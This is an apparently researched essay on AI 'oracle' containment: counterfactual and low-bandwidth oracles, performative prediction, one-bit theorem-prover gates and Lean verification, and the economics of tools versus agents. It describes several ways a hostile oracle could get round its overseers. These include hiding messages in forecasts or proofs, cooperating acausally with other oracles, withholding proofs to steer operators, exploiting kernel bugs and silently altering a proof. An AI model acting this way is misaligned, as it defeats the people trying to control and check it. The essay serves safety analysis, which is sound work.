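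A commenter on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's online announcement of the designs, suggested that the oracle could also assume that all its future answers would be erased, so that the operators could safely ask again. Armstrong replied that the oracle would then be forecasting a very unlikely world, in which the operators would probably behave oddly out of frustration at losing answer after answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of being erased, three erasures in a row happen once in a million attempts. He preferred to make erasures rarer.

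But rarer erasures mean slower learning. At 1%, the oracle gets 500 scored answers from about 50,000 questions, while at 0.1% it needs half a million. Long-range forecasts slow learning further, since a ten-year forecast takes ten years to score. The discussion thread *problems with counterfactual oracles* raises the problem that if training records a zero for every answer people read, the oracle may treat those zeros as information about its accuracy and learn the wrong thing. Commenters suggested skipping the update in those cases and training the oracle beforehand, which would solve much of the problem.

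The design also works only for outcomes that an automated system can measure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure, so a hospital would have to commit to running trials without seeing the oracle's answer. A low-bandwidth oracle can learn from a person's opinion of the results, but here that person would have to form the opinion without seeing the answer, and a machine would have to score the answer.

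*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the world model the oracle uses for planning. In reality, people read every answer. The designers would need to find and edit the part of the model that represents people reading the answer, which is hard in a neural network whose workings nobody understands.

### Would training produce such an oracle?

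A commenter on *Oracle paper* asked why the oracle wouldn't answer every question with a dangerous message, since somebody would eventually read one. Armstrong replied that an oracle with an episodic reward has no incentive to influence later episodes. Another commenter objected that this assumed the AI would "play nice". Armstrong answered that its designers choose the reward and can train it episode by episode.

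Choosing a reward doesn't guarantee that the trained system will pursue it. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, described the design as, in practice, ordinary training on examples with known answers that continues while the system is in use. Training favours systems that score well. A system whose only aim is the current score can behave exactly like one that has other aims and scores well for the time being, so training may produce either. Armstrong and O'Rourke's description of their designs as "both safe and useful" seemed wrong or misleading to Dai.

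Dai also worried about who would control the scoring in the future. If the oracle predicts that a hostile group will take over the system that records company profits, the answer that will score best is whatever the group decides to record. The group could therefore influence today's forecasts by rewarding the ones that help it.

In the discussion that followed, Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the automated scorer is a physical machine, and that a clever enough oracle might look for ways to tamper with it. Christiano replied that the usual training method, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to reduce the system's error, wouldn't favour tampering. Dai came to think that operators would need a system that tries to minimise its error while acting as if it couldn't influence the recorded outcome, even when it could. Nobody in the discussion could say how to ensure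 that training produced such an odd system.

This matters more for the counterfactual oracle than for the low-bandwidth one. A low-bandwidth oracle with the wrong aims still has to choose from the list, but a counterfactual oracle with the wrong aims can write anything to people who believe it has no reason to manipulate them. Operators could combine the designs by giving a counterfactual oracle a short list of answers, but the resulting system would have the drawbacks of both.

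### Oracles that cooperate

In *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, Armstrong himself pointed out another weakness. Several oracles might cooperate without communicating, because each can work out what the others will do.

Suppose two counterfactual oracles, A and B, each have a 1% chance of having their answer erased. B can earn a reward only when its answer is erased, and in 99% of those cases people will read A's answer. A could hide in its answer the design of a dangerous AI that would give B the maximum reward. A gains nothing directly from this, but if B works the same way, A can expect B to reach the same conclusion and do the same for A. People call this acausal trade because neither oracle's choice causes the other's. Each could hide the design in the least significant digits of a long forecast with little loss of accuracy. Low-bandwidth oracles could cooperate too,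 although it would take many of them to send enough bits.

Armstrong added that oracles wouldn't necessarily do this. It depends on how they make decisions, what their incentives are and what precautions their operators take. Somebody would also have to extract the design and build it, and rounding the forecasts would remove much of the space for hiding a design. Still, a developer that sells access to one model runs many copies of it at once, and identical copies are the best placed to predict one another.

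One commenter described a version that needs no bargaining. Suppose one oracle forecasts share prices and another forecasts crop yields, each by simulating a world that lacks itself but contains the other oracle. If the forecast share prices encode a dangerous AI, that AI could take control of farming and make the crop yields encode it too. An AI encoded in the forecast crop yields could manipulate share prices in the same way. Both forecasts would then be correct.

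The commenter proposed that each oracle assume its own algorithm outputs nothing, wherever that algorithm is running. Each would then forecast a world in which the other was the only oracle, and the loop would disappear. But each oracle would have to recognise every computation equivalent to its own, and the commenter admitted that "equivalent" might be hard to define.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

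Most forecasts are made for people to read. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a forecaster that is scored on forecasts people read and aims only for a high score. A forecast is called a fixed point if it is still correct after people have read it. In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a bank run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The three fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. All three forecasts are honest, but the bank is much safer if the AI forecasts 10%.

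The forecaster favors some of them over others because proper scoring rules give higher average scores when outcomes are easier to predict. Under a standard rule, the quadratic score, an honest forecast of 10% or 90% scores 0.82 on average, while one of 60% scores only 0.52. The forecaster can score even higher by exaggerating. By the formula in the example, announcing that a run is certain makes the actual chance of one 94.6% and gives an average score of 0.892, the highest available. A forecaster that aimed only to maximize its accuracy score would therefore cause a bank run and overstate its probability. *Predicting perverse donors* suggests that a purely predictive AI might also lead people into strange outcomes that nobody would otherwise have considered, if predicting those outcomes makes them happen.

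Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this is a general problem. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. For yes/no outcomes, designers can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like if they know a limit on how strongly forecasts affect the outcome. But such a rule is impractical because it makes accuracy matter exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In the team's simulations of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecasts were often substantially wrong.

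They found better results when the forecaster treats people's reactions as given while it adjusts its forecast, then observes the new reactions and adjusts again. The forecast for the company rose this way from 6 to 7.8 and eventually to 10.5. Under suitable conditions, the process reaches a fixed point without the forecaster preferring one fixed point over another. But which one it reaches depends on the starting forecast, so it could still end at the 90% chance of a bank run.

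In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) proposed making forecasters compete. Suppose a hospital gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%, and that one type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. No forecast can be right, because a forecast above 70% triggers the care and lowers the risk to 20%, while any other forecast leaves the risk at 90%. The closest a forecaster can get is 70%, which leaves these patients without the care they need.

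The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with the extra care and one without. But a single forecaster would still score higher if the hospital withheld the care, because a 90% death rate is more predictable than a 20% one. It would therefore falsely predict that the care increases deaths. The hospital would then withhold the care, so nobody would discover the error. Hudson would ask two forecasters for both forecasts and give each its own score minus the other's. Neither would then gain from making deaths more predictable, and one could outscore the other by exposing its false forecast.

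Hudson proved that a decision maker can find the best action this way, and small simulations with eight actions and eight outcomes gave matching results. The main proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. The scheme also requires forecasters to care only about their scores, because two forecasters that both wanted to be released would have a reason to cooperate.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues aim to train a forecaster that has no preferences about outcomes. An earlier paper on this approach, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), acknowledged that even a purely predictive AI could effectively choose among self-fulfilling prophecies. In the newer design, the system learns from a fixed set of data, and the effects of its own answers never influence the current round of training. It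 can predict what would happen if somebody published a given answer, but a separate program chooses which answer to release, using written rules that people can audit. If several forecasts would each come true if published, that program can choose the safest.

Bengio and colleagues proved an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training scores, multiplied by the most that training could increase that share. They argue that both numbers should be small because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors that training never rewards. The theorem doesn't prove that the numbers are small, and the argument doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes.

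Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objected to asking what would happen if nobody read the answer. Anyone who asks intends to read the answer, so it describes a situation they know won't occur. Heitzig would have the oracle report a range instead of a single number, using a rule that leaves it no choice about which range to report. In simple cases, one end of the range is what would happen if the oracle gave no answer, and the other is the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach from there. For the company, the range is 6 to 10.5. This result assumes that announcing a range never causes a reaction outside the range of reactions to the individual numbers in it.

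In Heitzig's example, a start-up founder asks the oracle for the company's chance of success, and forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be self-fulfilling. If the oracle gives no answer, the chance is 40%. The narrowest version of the rule gives values between 10% and 40%, with gaps. It leaves out 80% and 90% because repeated forecasting from 40% leads down to 10%. A version that includes every self-fulfilling forecast gives a range from 10% to 90%, from which the founder learns very little. With either version, the oracle has to estimate how people would react to answers it never gives, and those estimates are hard to check because people can observe only what happens after the answer it does give.

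## Answers that a machine can check

Forecasts are hard to check partly because an answer can change the outcome. A mathematical statement doesn't have this problem, since it is true or false whatever people do after hearing the answer. Many mathematical answers are also much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to 8,051 may take dozens of attempts, but someone given 83 and 97 can confirm them with one multiplication, without trusting whoever supplied them.

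Output restrictions therefore work best in mathematics. The operator can ignore the oracle's motives, allow almost no output, and still learn something that nobody knew.

### A theorem prover behind a gate

A LessWrong post, *pivotal acts using an unaligned agi*, describes how a machine could check the answers of an AI that nobody trusts. People write a theorem in a formal language, in which every symbol has an exact meaning. The AI searches for a proof and sends its attempt to a proof checker, a small program that tests each step against fixed rules of logic. The checker outputs one bit, "proved" or "not proved", and discards the proof.

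The AI can write a million-page proof, but no person ever reads it, and the automated checker would reject a bribe or a threat as an invalid step. If the checker works, the AI can't get a false theorem marked "proved", whereas a low-bandwidth oracle can give either of its two answers, even when that answer is wrong.

An answer of "not proved" is much less informative. The theorem may be false, the proof may be too hard to find, or the AI may have found a proof and withheld it. An AI with its own plans could withhold proofs to steer its operators towards some projects and away from others, just as an oracle could misuse "undetermined". The post calls this a potentially fatal obstacle. It suggests that operators replace an AI they suspect of withholding proofs, or decide in advance what they will ask after each possible response. Releasing every result at a fixed deadline would also stop the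 AI from signalling through its timing.

Operators can obtain a whole design by combining many bits, even if each theorem gives them only one. Suppose engineers write an exact specification for a circuit and ask for the shortest circuit that meets it, taking the first in alphabetical order if several are equally short. Only one circuit qualifies, so the AI cannot choose which one to supply. The engineers can then ask for the circuit's description one bit at a time, with a proof for each bit.

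The AI can prove that a suitable circuit beginning with 0 exists by giving an example, but it can't prove that none exists this way. The post's solution is an interactive proof, in which the checker asks the AI unpredictable questions. Suppose a colour-blind woman holds two balls that look identical to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. She hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the friend whether she swapped them. If the balls were identical, the friend would have to guess, and would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row. Computer scientists have proved that exchanges of this kind can settle any yes/no question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. It is unclear how much extra work they would require of the AI.

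### What "proved" means

Mathematicians already use most of this machinery. The most popular version is Lean, a formal language with its own proof checker. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) introduces Lean to people who have never used it. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can build on.

A successful check guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what people intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. Buzzard's two-line Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Operators of a one-bit oracle would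 see only "not proved" and might conclude that Fermat was wrong. Accidentally making a statement easy to prove is worse, because the oracle would return "proved" and the result would look like a discovery.

An expert can spot a mistake in two lines, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom produced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which catalogues the basic building blocks of symmetry. The meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. That is reasonable evidence when everyone involved is honest,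 but a hostile AI that wrote the definitions could have made them easy to satisfy.

The checker can also have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an old problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the false proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every Lean proof. The proof also passed an out-of-date copy of an independent checker, which had a different bug. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after receiving the report.

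In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main one had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported such cases. An OpenAI system specialised in cybersecurity had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker caught every one. A second checker therefore helps, though an attacker who can study both may find a way past both.

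Lean's developers have since proved a checker correct. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Anthropic's Claude models, closely supervised by Joachim Breitner, wrote the new checker and a proof that it accepts only what holds in standard set theory. The proof doesn't cover the software that translates the checker into machine code and runs it, so Breitner made a second version in another programming language, assuming that the same fault is unlikely to affect both.

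In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. Operators of a sealed, hostile oracle couldn't assume the same of it, because the checker would be its only way out. Securing the checker would still be easier than protecting a human reader from manipulation, since nobody can prove mathematically what a person will believe.

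Discarding the proof matters too, because an AI could hide a message in it, as in the report on crop yields. If each line of a 17-million-line proof allowed a free choice between two options, the message could be about two megabytes long, enough for three novels. A proof file can also contain code that runs when somebody opens it. Buzzard compiled one enormous AI-written proof in a sandbox because in theory it could have deleted his files.

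### What AI mathematics has delivered

In October 2025, an AI-written Lean proof settled one of the many problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed, according to a timeline by the Lean FRO, which develops Lean. Much larger results followed in 2026.

| Result | Date | What Lean checked | What human readers had to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Densest packing of spheres in 24 dimensions | March 2026 | The whole proof | The original proof, which mathematicians had already published |
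| Fermat's Last Theorem | September 2026 | The whole proof, in 13 million lines | The original proof, which mathematicians accepted in the 1990s |
| Navier–Stokes equations: a fluid under an outside force can "blow up" | September 2026 | The theorem | OpenAI's written paper, which differs from the Lean proof in places |
| 722 papers from OpenAI | October 2026 | At least part of about 45% of them | All the rest |
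| Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | The whole proof, in 17 million lines | The formal statement only, because the author released no written version of the proof |

The first two were translations of known proofs, so they show more about how little labor checking now takes than about how much AI can discover. According to Hales, people needed about 20 work-years to produce the 500,000-line formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest packing of spheres in three dimensions. Anthropic's system generated the Fermat proof, which is 26 times as long, in 11 days.

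The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and released the proof on 20 November. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Volunteers had used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem matched Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted long before. They had also run several checkers on an inert export of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original files could not affect the checks. Producing the proof had taken months, but *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one of these checkers needed less than 28 minutes.

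Human readers are slower than a machine checker and miss more errors. On the same day, another mathematician posted a 940-page proof, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI, of a more general form of the hypothesis. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that an expert had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of its posting, several people had used AI models to find problems in it. OpenAI's October papers suggest the same. The company has retracted three of them because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code.

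A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't check its main theorem. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper.

Nobody obtained these results through a one-bit channel. Alpöge guided Claude for months, reading and replying as he went, so a misaligned model would have had many chances to influence him. Most of OpenAI's October results, however, came from a single prompt, which is close to how people would use a sealed theorem prover. The Riemann proof is also so hard to read that mathematicians have so far learned little from it beyond the one bit, that the hypothesis is true. Explaining why it is true may take years.

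### Programs with proofs

Software is the most valuable kind of work that a machine can partly check. The usual method is to test a program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the correct ones. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) compare tests to automated checklists. Tests are simple and very useful, but they cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try. If an AI wrote a login program that also accepted one secret 64-bit password, a tester trying a billion passwords a second would need almost 600 years to try them all.

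A formal proof covers every input. If engineers specify that the program admits only registered users, no valid proof can exist for the version with the secret password. Sarma and Hay noted in 2017 that such proofs were often harder to construct than the software itself, so industry used them only where mistakes had very serious consequences. Claude's proof of a working Lean checker suggests that the effort required is now falling quickly.

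Writing the specification is still hard. An engineer who wants a program to sort a list of names might require only that the output be in alphabetical order, but a program that always returns an empty list would meet that requirement. Requiring the output to contain the same names as the input fixes this, but the specification still allows the program to take a year, or to email the list to a stranger. A hostile AI would look for such omissions. Extracting the first program that meets the specification, as in the circuit example, would stop the AI from choosing which omission to exploit, but the program might still be bad.

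*Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes relying on such proofs much more widely. People would let powerful AI systems design and carry out actions only with machine-checkable proofs of safety, which would be valid even if the systems that wrote them were misaligned. The paper argues that where no proof exists, malicious systems will very likely find and exploit weaknesses.

The argument is convincing for properties that people can define exactly. For example, a manufacturer could prove that a machine for making DNA will never produce a sequence on a list of known pathogens. The proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list, or a thief who replaces the machine's control chip. "Harmless to people" has no exact definition. Also, a proof about a mathematical model of the world holds in the real world only as far as the model is accurate.

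### Short answers and long explanations

When people must check answers themselves, the advice to keep answers short conflicts with the advice to check them. Suppose engineers ask an oracle about a bridge, and it may answer only "safe" or "unsafe". It can't make a persuasive argument, but the engineers can't audit its verdict either. If it writes a fifty-page explanation instead, they can examine the calculations, but they are exposed to fifty pages of text from a system that may be trying to mislead them. A theorem prover avoids this conflict because a program checks the long text and people see only the verdict.

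Some questions have short answers that people can check. If the bridge has 200 welds, the oracle needs only eight bits to name one that has cracked, and an inspector can scan that weld in an afternoon. But if the oracle reports no cracks, the inspector has to scan all 200 welds to be sure, which is the work the engineers hoped to avoid. The operators could also give the full explanation to specialists who report only whether it is sound, but specialists are slower than a machine proof checker, and the oracle can persuade them.

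When a machine checks a proof and people read an explanation alongside it, nothing guarantees that the two match. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is negative at *x* = 0. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the result, so a reader who saw only the written proof and the successful check would have believed the wrong factorization.

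Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work too. In one place, the bound stated in the paper is stronger than the one the Lean code proves, and in another, the paper and the code use substantially different arguments. They say that the Lean check can't show that the paper is right, but they don't say that it is wrong. This is a nuisance for mathematicians, but it is more dangerous for an operator dealing with a hostile oracle, because the check would make unchecked text seem verified.

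### Which questions to ask

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom advised operators to prefer questions whose answers they can check and solutions they can reverse. A check can catch a bad answer before anyone acts on it, and reversibility limits the damage if the check misses one.

Suppose a city asks an oracle for better traffic-light timings. The city can test them in a simulator first, and engineers can restore the old timings if the new ones cause jams. Asking the same oracle for a bacterium that eats plastic waste would be far more dangerous, because a laboratory can't test it in every river and nobody can recall it after release. Reversibility helps only if somebody notices the harm in time. By the time anyone notices a slow poison in a water supply, or an economy's dependence on the oracle, it may be too late to reverse.

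The advice is sensible, but it rules out a great deal. *pivotal acts using an unaligned agi* identifies the lack of a mathematical definition of the questions people want to solve as its main obstacle. Most of the work that people pay for, including advice, management and design, lacks such a definition too. A company deciding whether to merge two departments can't write "better run" as a theorem. It can try the merger, but that is expensive to undo, and nobody will know how the company would have done without it.

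Machines can partly check much of this work. For example, software can confirm that a school built to an architect's plan will stand up, meet the fire code and stay within budget, but not that children will learn well there. An AI that gains only by passing the checks has no incentive to design a school where they will.

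## Why a tightly restricted system is worth less

Buyers usually want an AI system to produce something long and new, such as a report or a program, or to do a job from start to finish. A tight output restriction makes both harder because each answer carries less information, a person has to carry out or approve every step, and the system can't see how its work turned out and correct it. A system limited to a list of answers written in advance, for example, couldn't produce a good design for a school or most other things people pay for.

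### A program in yes-or-no answers

A user can get a whole program out of a yes/no oracle one bit at a time, but the labour is expensive. Suppose a small company needs a program 40,000 bits long, which is 5,000 characters or about 150 lines, and an employee spends ten seconds on each bit. If the oracle's answers all describe the same program and the employee makes no mistakes, the 40,000 questions take 400,000 seconds, or about 111 hours, which is nearly three working weeks. At $60 an hour, the labour costs about $6,700.

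An oracle that could write freely would produce the same program in about 1,500 tokens, the short pieces of text that developers charge for. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens for the models it announces, so the program would cost about six cents.

A script could ask the questions and save the wages, unless the operators also cap the number of answers for safety. Under a 30-bit cap, the company would get less than a thousandth of its program.

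Asking better questions helps more than asking them faster. If the company has already found 1,000 programs that might do the job, ten yes/no questions are enough to pick out the best one in under two minutes. A narrow channel works well for choosing among existing options, but very badly for delivering something new.

### The price of approval

An agent can carry out long tasks, but its operator may require a person to approve each action before it takes effect. Suppose an agent needs 200 steps to repair a fault in an online shop, and a technician who costs $60 an hour spends 30 seconds approving each one. Even if the technician is always at the desk and never makes a mistake, approval takes 100 minutes and costs $100, on top of the cost of the agent.

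Requiring approvals also slows the job down. If each step takes the agent ten seconds, it could finish alone in 33 minutes, but with approvals it takes 133. Anthropic sells a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times faster for twice the price. If every step ran 2.5 times faster, the repair would still take 113 minutes with approvals, so the company would have little reason to pay for the extra speed.

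These assumptions are generous. A technician with other work to do might take five minutes to notice each request, which would add nearly 17 hours. If the system may only give advice, and the technician spends two minutes carrying out each step by hand, the labour costs $400.

Operators can reduce this cost by requiring approval only for steps that have effects outside a sandbox. If ten of the 200 steps send a message, take a payment or change the live shop, approving them costs $5. But someone has to sort the steps correctly, and a step that looks harmless, such as fetching a web page, can leak data.

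### Working without feedback

Suppose a program has 20 parts and a system gets each part right 95% of the time. An oracle that has to deliver the whole program in one answer, without running it, will produce a working program only about 36% of the time, because 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. An agent that can test each part and rewrite a faulty one once will produce a working program about 95% of the time, assuming that the tests catch every fault and the second attempt is as reliable as the first. The two are equally skilled, and the agent does better only because it can find and fix its mistakes.

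The oracle's operator could run the tests and report the faults, but that brings back the labour costs. It also turns a single answer into a conversation, which gives a misaligned system more chances to influence the operator.

An AI agent can get some feedback without access to the outside world, such as by running software tests inside a sandbox as often as needed. But a sandbox can't show whether customers will like a new shop or whether a drug works in patients, so containment reduces a system's usefulness most on jobs where nobody can simulate the relevant part of the world well enough.

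### Advice against action

The best-known case against restricting AI systems to advice is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that the writer Gwern Branwen first published in 2016. A "tool AI" only supplies information for people to act on, as a route planner does. Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools because they are more useful to buyers and will be more intelligent.

The economic argument against tight restrictions is that human overseers become the slowest part of the process. If an overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the program can at most double the speed of those decisions, while a rival without an overseer has no such limit. Overseers may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, the human players at first chose most of the moves. From about 2007, Gwern writes,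 human mistakes increasingly decided games, including some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Buyers also rarely want advice for its own sake. They usually want it to get something done, as when someone asks for directions in order to reach a place.

Gwern also argues that a system that chooses which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a problem will learn faster than one that takes whatever people give it. Similarly, medical trials can often stop early if researchers check the results as they come in. An agent can also choose not to act, so Gwern concludes that an agent with enough experience to know when acting doesn't help will do at least as well as a tool.

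The economic argument is strong, and the 200-step repair illustrates it. The argument about intelligence is a weaker objection to output restrictions, because most of the choices Gwern describes happen inside the system. A theorem prover can decide which approach to try and how long to spend on it, then output a single bit. Of the choices Gwern describes, only experiments on the outside world require more output.

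Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, began defending tools in 2011, and Gwern quotes him at length. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. An agent would make the same calculation but act on the result instead of displaying it. He argued that programmers can separate those two steps in nearly all software, so they can build a very capable system that stops after the first. He expected such a tool to be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent. He may have been right about both, but that doesn't answer the economic argument, because a very useful tool can still lose its customers to an agent that saves them the remaining work.

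The two steps may also be hard to keep apart in a more capable system. *Tools want to become agents* points out that if people ask a tool for the best plan using all their resources, the tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. The online discussion *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* includes the example of a medical system that chooses what to report based on how it will affect the patient, and gets rid of a disease by frightening the patient to death. A commenter replied that such a system would be an agent, since a tool would work out the answer separately from how to present it. The commenter also admitted that the more specific the argument became, the less confident they were that most powerful AI systems would be built like tools.

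Another reply is that agents will win many markets but don't need broad powers. A trading program acts in a tiny fraction of a second without approval, but it can only place, change and cancel orders, and the firm can cap their size. A tool can also be intelligent. Language models get much of their ability from learning to predict a fixed body of text, without acting on anything. Gwern answers that much of that text records people pursuing aims, so a model can learn to act by predicting it. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could already imitate agents well.

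### From text box to agent

Since 2022, commercial products have developed much as Gwern predicted.

| Date | Product | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Conversation in text only |
| March 2023 | ChatGPT plugins (OpenAI) | Reading web pages, running code, using other companies' services |
| October 2024 | Computer use (Anthropic) | Operating a computer through its screen, cursor and keyboard |
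| January 2025 | Operator (OpenAI) | Filling in forms and placing orders on websites |
| February 2025 | Claude Code (Anthropic) | Editing files and running commands on a programmer's computer |
| September 2026 | Agents API (OpenAI) | Long-running agents that other companies can build into their products |
| October 2026 | Additions to the Agents API | Agents that schedule their own follow-up work; a model that approves their requests |

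When OpenAI introduced plugins, it said that a language model could draw only on its training data, and could write instructions but not carry them out. The first version ran code in a sandbox, and its browser could retrieve pages but not submit forms, which OpenAI described as a safety measure. Less than two years later, OpenAI's Operator was filling in forms, which the company said would save people time on everyday tasks. Explaining its computer use feature, Anthropic said that a vast amount of work happens on computers, and that a model able to use ordinary software could do jobs earlier AI assistants couldn't.

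By 2026 the remaining restriction was often a person's approval, and OpenAI began to make that optional too. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), its list of changes for developers, records the release of the Agents API on 10 September and the addition of a web browser on 29 September. From 23 October, agents could schedule their own follow-up tasks. A week later, customers could let a model approve or deny some of an agent's requests for permission. For the online shop, this last change could replace much of the $100 in wages with a charge for extra tokens, but the technician would no longer see those steps before they took effect.

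OpenAI kept some limits on GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September for its hardest work. The customer's own software still handles signing in to websites and approving access to them, and a separate monitor can stop the model if it detects signs of misalignment.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them. The companies give the same reasons, although rivalry between them also speeds up each step toward agents.

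### What buyers pay for

Coding agents were the first agents to earn a great deal of money. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that Claude Code's revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year, about six months after its general release, and in February 2026 that the rate had passed $2.5 billion. Programming suits agents unusually well because the output is long, the work takes many steps, and tests give immediate feedback. The revenue doesn't show how much of the value comes from letting the model output more, because people had also paid for models that only suggested code.

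The Remote Labor Index covers a broader range of work. It tests whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations, data analysis and web applications. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. The score is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the index includes 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. Spending $100 on approvals would use up a sixth of that fee, and spending $400 to carry out 200 steps by hand would use up two thirds.

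The best AI agent scored 2.5% on an index of remote projects in October 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised the record to 4.17%, and Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% by July 2026. Hinchcliffe (2026) reports in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, using Anthropic's figures, that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. Hinchcliffe stresses that this doesn't mean AI could do 41.3% of the world's jobs, because the index covers only selected remote projects.

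An oracle limited to short answers would score zero, since every project asks for finished files. But the index doesn't compare the same model with and without its tools, so the increase doesn't measure what a wider channel adds. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 新智元, describes several things that contributed to the July results. Agents had 24 hours for each project and could operate a computer. A second agent played a demanding client, opening the files, comparing them with the instructions and sending faulty work back. The Center for AI Safety credited this loop with turning extra spending into better work. This is evidence that feedback helps, although the feedback came from another AI system, not the outside world. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models.

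Even with few limits on their output, AI agents fall short on many ordinary jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on work that staff regularly do at Epoch AI, a research group, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. None of the six newer models tested in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. These results fit the warning in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) that the Remote Labor Index and similar tests use well-defined, fairly self-contained tasks, so high scores wouldn't mean that AI could take over whole professions.

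These shortcomings mean that requiring human approval adds less work than it otherwise would. If an employee has to check and finish an agent's work anyway, some of the time spent on approval isn't extra. That saving will shrink as agents improve.

### Narrow products that sell

A system with a narrow output channel can still be viable. Banks have used FICO's Falcon system since the 1990s to score card payments from 1 to 999 according to how likely they are to be fraudulent, which takes about ten bits per payment. This is enough to be useful because a bank that handles millions of payments a day mainly needs to know which to block and which to send to its staff.

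Some medical products output even less. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. If the photographs are good enough, the system gives one of two results: see an eye specialist, or have another test in a year. No doctor needs to interpret the images, which makes the system valuable to clinics without an eye specialist.

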